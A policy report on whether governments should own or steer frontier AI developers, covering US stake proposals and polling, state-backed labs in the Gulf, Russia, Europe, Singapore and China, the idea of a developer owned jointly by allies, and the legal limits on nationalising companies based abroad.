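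However, the tax applies to all companies at the same rate, so it gives officials no incentive to favour one company over an equally profitable rival. They would have an incentive to favour OpenAI if the government owned part of it and none of Anthropic. Altman's condition that every leading lab give the same percentage would remove most of this incentive, but officials would still have a reason to favour those labs over a new company that had not yet joined the fund.

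Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) suggests that the donations may in effect be a cut that Trump is demanding in return for leaving the companies alone, and asks how the money would reach the public. The timing gives some support to this suspicion, because OpenAI's offer became public only days after officials had delayed its new model. However, Altman had first raised the idea more than a year earlier. A law that fixed the percentage and dates would leave less room for such bargaining than private talks do.

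Designers of a fund would also have to decide who votes its shares. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, warns that creating a fund would involve many hard choices. Norway's oil fund stays at a distance from individual companies by investing almost entirely abroad and usually holding only a percent or two of each. An American fund that held half of the American AI industry could not do the same.

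### What the polls measured

The most widely quoted figure is that 69 per cent of Americans support taking half of the AI companies' stock. It comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. A randomly chosen half of the sample read that a senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it.

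| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| Republicans who support it | 59% | 48% |

Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for the whole sample, which means about 4 points for each half, so the overall drop from 69 to 64 per cent could be due to chance. The 11-point drop among Republicans, reported in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), is less likely to be due to chance, although it is based on fewer people.

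The question did not offer "don't know" as an answer, which probably affected the result a great deal. In the same survey, 35 per cent were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say on AI safety, and 56 per cent did not know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic as a judge of a model's safety. Many of these people would have had to guess about the stock transfer, and most of those who supported it did so only "somewhat". The question also mentioned a benefit to the public but no drawback, and it came after questions about biological weapons and job losses. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists wording effects among the reasons for caution, along with objections about property rights and investment.

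Support for a related idea was lower when people chose policies from a list. In early June, about 1,000 adults ticked the policies they wanted for Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The most popular was a tax on AI that would pay a dividend, which only 39.9 per cent chose. In August 2025, just after the Intel deal, PUP Research polled 600 people online and found what it called clear support in both parties for the government's action.

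Americans agreed more about government control of AI than about government ownership. In the June survey, 81 per cent of respondents, including 80 per cent of Republicans, supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. A president could gain more power over AI developers with broad public support and without the government taking shares in them.

### What would move Washington towards ownership

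The Cairo Review expects the government to increase its control over AI developers in stages. It would first require them to report on their models, large computing clusters and accidents. It would then permit risky releases only on certain conditions, and have a say over who may use them. After that, it would draw the labs into its own operations through secure facilities, classified projects and priority access to chips and power. It would seriously consider taking ownership only if all these steps failed or a crisis intervened.

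By late 2026 the United States had started every stage but finished none. Developers let federal testers examine their models, but only voluntarily. Officials had held back two models, though no law clearly defined when they could. Intelligence agencies used the models in secret work, but the companies still decided what to build. The government can evidently start a later stage before finishing an earlier one, so the stages are less useful as a timetable than as a list of cheaper options that officials would probably try before buying anything.

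Four events could speed this up, in The Cairo Review's view:

- a model passes a widely recognised danger point, for example in cyberattacks, biology or automated research
- the government learns too late about a major training run or a jump in ability
- the armed forces come to depend on a developer's models
- China makes a breakthrough or gains a military advantage from AI

Of the conditions that might lead to nationalisation, danger may be the closest to being met. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and in November the company told investors that it had met its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos suggests that military dependence is also growing. These are reasons for more government control, but officials have so far obtained it without buying a developer. They would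 have a reason to go further if a company with no close rival refused an order, courts upheld the refusal, and Congress considered the model too important to leave in the company's hands. Anthropic did refuse in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon had another supplier.

The list leaves out bankruptcy, which led to several of the railway takeovers. If a developer that the intelligence agencies relied on ran out of money, the government would have to act quickly, and it might already own some of the shares. It could still avoid a takeover by signing a contract large enough to attract a private buyer, as the Pentagon did for Iridium in 2000.

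## State-owned and state-backed AI developers outside the United States

Several governments already own an AI developer or pay for most of its work. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia do this through state companies and research institutes, while Switzerland, Spain and Singapore rely on universities and public supercomputers. Some of the models are very good in the local language, but none has caught up with the best American or Chinese ones. Only China's developers come close to the American leaders, and the Chinese government mostly leaves them in private hands and steers them.

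### The Gulf states and Russia

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The model briefly led the main public ranking of open-weight models. TII has since concentrated on smaller models and on Arabic. Computer Weekly reports that a 3-billion-parameter version of its Falcon-H1 Arabic scored 61.87 per cent on a broad test of Arabic, over ten points more than the leading 4-billion-parameter models. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) describes a model for the dialect and culture of the Emirates that TII released in October 2026.

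Abu Dhabi's largest models come from its state-funded AI university, MBZUAI. In September, the university announced K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). It published the training data and code as well as the weights, which few developers do.

G42, a company also based in Abu Dhabi, has state and private shareholders, including Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of the president. G42 worked with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras on a reasoning model, K2 Think V2, but its biggest project is a set of data centres for OpenAI and other customers on a campus planned to use 5 gigawatts. Mubadala and G42 founded an investment company, MGX, which has bought shares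 in OpenAI and xAI.

The UAE has reportedly spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey. In return for American chips, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Saudi Arabia put its main AI projects into one company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain is owned by the Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs, and the state oil company Aramco agreed later that year to take a minority stake. Humain runs an Arabic chatbot on ALLaM, a model that a government agency had begun developing. The company plans to spend more than $100 billion and to build up 2,200 megawatts of data centres. In November 2025 the United States let it buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski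 estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so this first batch would use only 2 or 3 per cent of the planned capacity.

Sber is Russia's largest bank. The finance ministry bought half of it, plus one share, from the central bank in 2020. Sber pays for its AI models out of its banking profits. Its latest model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, has 432 billion parameters, and anyone can download it (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). A Sber executive quoted by Mid-East.Info calls this "true technological sovereignty" because Russian companies can run the model on their own machines and keep their data to themselves.

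Western sanctions have stopped Sber from buying Nvidia's chips legally since 2022. The previous version of Sber's GigaChat ranked 22nd on a set of Russian-language tests, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers GigaChat a niche product.

### Public models in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore

Two federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They had about 20 million francs of public money for four years of AI research, and time on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Training the largest version took about 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $18 million at $3 an hour, a plausible price at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much every eight hours just on computing it rented at short notice.

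One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that they aim to produce a trustworthy model that others can build on, rather than to match Anthropic. About 40 per cent of the model's training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents, such as those of its migration office, without sending them to a foreign company.

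Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the model has been downloaded more than four million times, but that its team knows of only about 70 outside uses. One engineer who works with Apertus estimated that it was two years behind the best American models when it came out. A digital agency in Zurich tested it and decided it was not ready for clients. Some of the gap with American models comes from the developers' choice to train only on data they can publish and have a right to use.

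The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's model, ALIA, on a supercomputer with 4,480 Nvidia chips, paying special attention to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Spanish government owns 60 per cent of the centre, the Catalan government 30 per cent and a public university the rest.

In 2023 Singapore announced a S$70 million programme for models that understand south-east Asian languages. The government-funded organisation AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, but it now mostly takes open-weight models from companies such as Google and Alibaba and trains them further on regional languages. Ibrahim reports that it has also adapted the Swiss model Apertus, because it could check exactly what data Apertus was trained on.

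### How the models score

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests into one score out of 100. Version 5.0 of its index, introduced in autumn 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Raschka, 2026). The tests are mostly in English.

| Developer | Who owns or funds it | Money and computing | Recent model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
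| TII, UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Budget not known; 4,096 rented chips in 2023 | Falcon-Emirati | 16 for an older small model, on an earlier version |
| MBZUAI, UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Not known | K2 Horizon | 31 |
| G42, UAE | State fund, Microsoft and others | $1.5bn from Microsoft; data centres on a 5-gigawatt campus | K2 Think V2, with MBZUAI | 11 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | Over $100bn and 2,200 megawatts planned | ALLaM | Not known |
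| Sber, Russia | Russian state, just over half | Bank profits; few legal sources of chips | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Not known |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Federal universities | 20m francs; 6m chip-hours for the first large model | Apertus 1.5 | 7.7 for the first version, on an earlier version |
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | National and regional government, public university | 4,480 chips, shared with other research | ALIA-40B | Not known |
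| AI Singapore | Government | S$70m | SEA-LION | Not known |

Raschka warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index, so these scores cannot properly rank the models. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives that model an estimated score of 11, compared with a median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size. Aigazine gives the small Falcon model a score of 16. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* gives that model 7.7, which apparently also comes from an older version of the index.

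K2 Horizon's score of 31 from Artificial Analysis is harder to interpret because it is unclear which version of the index it comes from. If it comes from version 5.0, the university is ahead of Mistral, the leading French developer, whose Large 4 scored 26.0 in early November. If it comes from the version in use when K2 Horizon was launched, it should be compared with the scores of Chinese companies' models, which are far higher. Willison (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had scored 53.

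Even a full set of scores from one version of the index would not show how state ownership affects a developer. Sber cannot legally buy the best chips. The Swiss team has a tiny budget and gave up training data for openness. Abu Dhabi had few AI researchers and had to recruit from abroad. Private companies in these countries would face many of the same difficulties, and Mistral, which is private, is also well behind the leaders. The index also puts almost no weight on Arabic or Romansh, though supporting such languages is the main reason some of these models exist.

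A "sovereign AI" index by the research firm Counterpoint has the opposite bias, because government-led ownership is one of its four criteria. Falcon H1 came first in the index, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, but this cannot be evidence that government ownership works.

The results show that money and political will have not been enough so far. In *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), Vincent, Bau and colleagues argued for models that public bodies fund and govern, but warned that such models must be competitive or "risk irrelevance". They thought a weak public model could still be worth having, because officials who have built one better understand what they are regulating.

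### How China steers private developers

The gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of the Chinese models come from private-sector companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with money from his hedge fund, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed company.

Since August 2023, companies have had to file details with China's internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. They must show, for example, that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. The regulator can therefore keep a product off the market without owning any part of the company.

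The state is also a major customer and supplier. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the central government's companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity and share it with AI projects. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing and to have models evaluated. A developer that wants cheap computing or public contracts has good reason to follow official priorities.

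Those priorities can slow a developer down. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials reportedly encouraged it to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

Small shareholdings let officials see how a company works from the inside. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. These stakes work much like the golden share in U.S. Steel. Chinese cities also invest in AI developers, partly to attract jobs. In 2025 funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model and DeepSeek's had the same score in August 2026, so minority government shareholders have not obviously held Zhipu back, though two companies are too few to prove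 much.

The Cairo Review gives two main reasons why Beijing has not gone further. The government already has most of the control it wants, and a takeover could damage what makes the companies useful. A nationalised lab might lose its best researchers, release models more slowly and spend its time reporting to officials. In policy papers, the government promises to support private firms, pay scientists better and let them move between companies and institutes. It could break these promises, but they suggest that officials take the danger seriously.

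Beijing might reconsider nationalisation in a war over Taiwan, after a serious accident, or if the United States made a breakthrough while China still depended on companies whose aims differed from the state's. It might also do so if one lab became indispensable and resisted instructions, or if developers moved their computing abroad. Even then, The Cairo Review predicts that officials would start with stricter licences, party representatives inside the company and control over the company's chips.

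The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved in military work as American labs. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish its evidence. If the official was right, DeepSeek provided this help without a change of ownership.

China's record fits neither side of the American debate well. Its government faces few legal limits on seizing companies but has chosen not to seize its AI developers, which suggests that it expects a takeover to do harm. However, it does not leave them to the market either.

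### Why countries want a model of their own

"Sovereign AI" means that a country can build or run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. The fear of losing access became much more concrete in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US government required a licence for any foreigner to use Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans. Access returned on 1 July. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

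Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. It has rarely had reason to do that to an ally, but the possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. Russia and China also have their own systems. American AI developers have a commercial reason to keep serving foreigners, who bring in a growing part of their revenue, but this did not help in June because the government made the decision.

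A second fear is about security. If attackers use the best models to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, defenders need models that are about as good. An open-weight model is a partial substitute, since nobody can switch off a copy that a country already holds. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, on 41 known flaws, it never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models managed it on an average of 20 flaws.

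A government that relied on Kimi K3 could therefore sort alerts, review code and decide what to repair first, but its opponents might have a much better model. Woodward and Rogoyski say most successful attacks still exploit old passwords and unrepaired software. They think a country with little money would get more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

Of the reasons for a government to back its own AI developer, language and law are perhaps the easiest to address. American developers earn little from supporting Romansh or the Emirati dialect, and a US court can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A government can deal with both problems by adapting an open-weight model and running it on computers it controls, as Ticino does.

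### The cost, and the chips

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for a leading lab in 2026, costs $3–5 billion. The European Union hopes to help pay for four or five such clusters, while Elon Musk's company already has about 550,000 newer chips at one site. The cost of matching older models falls quickly, so a determined country can always build a model as capable as those of the previous year.

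For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying something more modest:

| What the country gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model adapted to the national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

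State ownership or backing does not free a country from foreign suppliers. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for leading models. In one survey, about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually American. A government that replaces an American cloud company with its own data centre still uses American chips.

Dependence on chips is less urgent than dependence on a rented model, because chips already installed keep working for years after a government bans exports. The buyer therefore has time to find another supplier, whereas a rented model stops working the day its developer withdraws it. That advantage might not last, since researchers have proposed chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, and a foreign government could be one of those parties.

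The argument for sovereignty also does not require state ownership. France gains nearly as much from a private French developer as from a public one, provided that the company stays French. The usual danger is a sale to a foreign buyer, as when Google bought DeepMind, a leading British lab, for about £400 million in 2014. British ministers can now block such purchases under a 2021 law, but it does not cover deals completed before November 2020.

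### Britain, France and Canada

Britain's state backing for AI is fairly modest. The government has promised £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and it grew about tenfold in the first year. The country's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster at a leading lab draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies has been using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

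In April 2026 the government's Sovereign AI Unit also began investing £500 million in British AI firms. At Anthropic's November share price, the whole sum would have bought about 0.04 per cent of the company. The money can make the state a significant shareholder in start-ups, but not in a leading lab or any company close to that size.

The French state owns a small stake in the French developer Mistral through Bpifrance, its investment bank. Mistral's largest shareholder is ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, which took about 11 per cent in September 2025 when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The French state has more influence as a customer, especially through the armed forces, than as a shareholder, and it can block a foreign takeover.

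The French government has been more willing to own hardware. In 2025 it agreed to buy the supercomputer business of Atos, a French technology company in financial trouble, for up to €410 million. Atos's machines run simulations for France's nuclear weapons, so the government did not want a foreign company to buy the business. This is an ordinary nationalisation, in that the owner was failing and the state could not easily replace the asset.

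The Canadian government has supported AI developers mostly by paying for computing. In December 2024 it promised up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a developer in Toronto, use a new data centre in Canada. Cohere chose an American company, CoreWeave, to run the data centre. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada bought shares in Cohere in 2025. A pension fund for federal employees had invested in 2024, but it has a duty to its pensioners and does not take orders from ministers about AI.

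The government stakes in Mistral and Cohere are too small to give either state control of the company. They give the state a share of any profit and early warning if the company wants to sell itself. They also help a young company raise money from other investors, which may be their most valuable effect at this stage.

### A developer owned jointly by allies

Governments that cannot afford a leading lab could share one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Belfield proposed a partnership led by the United States. Its members would include allies such as Britain, the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The partners would start with a pilot project, add money if it worked and eventually fold the remaining large AI projects into it.

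People often call such a plan "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member countries built together because none could pay for the largest particle accelerators alone. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, since AI has military uses and the partners would want to keep it from their rivals. The United States led that programme, and allies paid into it at three levels. Those that paid more got more technology, more say and earlier deliveries.

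Belfield ranks an allied project above both private labs and a purely American state project for legitimacy, safety, peace, relations with rival countries and resistance to misuse. Several democratic governments would have to agree before anyone could abuse the system, and rivals might find it less threatening than an American monopoly. The allied project ranks second for security, because more people would have access, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments. Joint decisions could be slow, and the multinational F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

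When Belfield wrote, training seemed likely to soon cost more than almost any company could pay, so sharing the cost with allies was one of the main attractions. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed commitments of up to $1.6 trillion, backed by private money. Unless investors lose patience, the United States needs its allies' money less than Belfield expected.

The United States still needs chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and the most advanced chips from Taiwan. Belfield thinks this gives the allies some leverage, because they could threaten to start a joint project without the United States. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American forces to deter China, so the threat is not very convincing.

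The F-35 programme also shows how little joint ownership may protect a junior partner. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion into the programme by July 2019, when it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system. The United States then expelled Turkey and kept the aircraft Turkey had ordered. An ally that joined an AI project to avoid being cut off would therefore need its own copy of the weights, and enough chips on its own soil to run them, as well as a share in the project.

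### Why a government cannot take a developer based abroad

A nationalisation law works only where the government that passed it can enforce it. If the British Parliament passed an act transferring OpenAI to the British Treasury, an American court would ignore it, because the company's shares, managers and contracts are under American law. In 1965 a federal appeal court in New York refused to let Iraq's government collect money that the country's last king had kept in an American bank, even though Iraq had confiscated the money by decree.

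Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal in 1956 was also limited to assets in Egypt. Under a settlement two years later, the old canal company kept its investments abroad and received compensation for the canal and the property along it. The company continued in France as a finance and industrial group.

A government can take over a foreign company's local subsidiary, but the results depend on how much of the business is in that country. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

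Britain could nationalise Google DeepMind's London company, including its offices, employment contracts and any model weights stored in the country. But Alphabet could cut the company off from Alphabet's computers in the United States within minutes.
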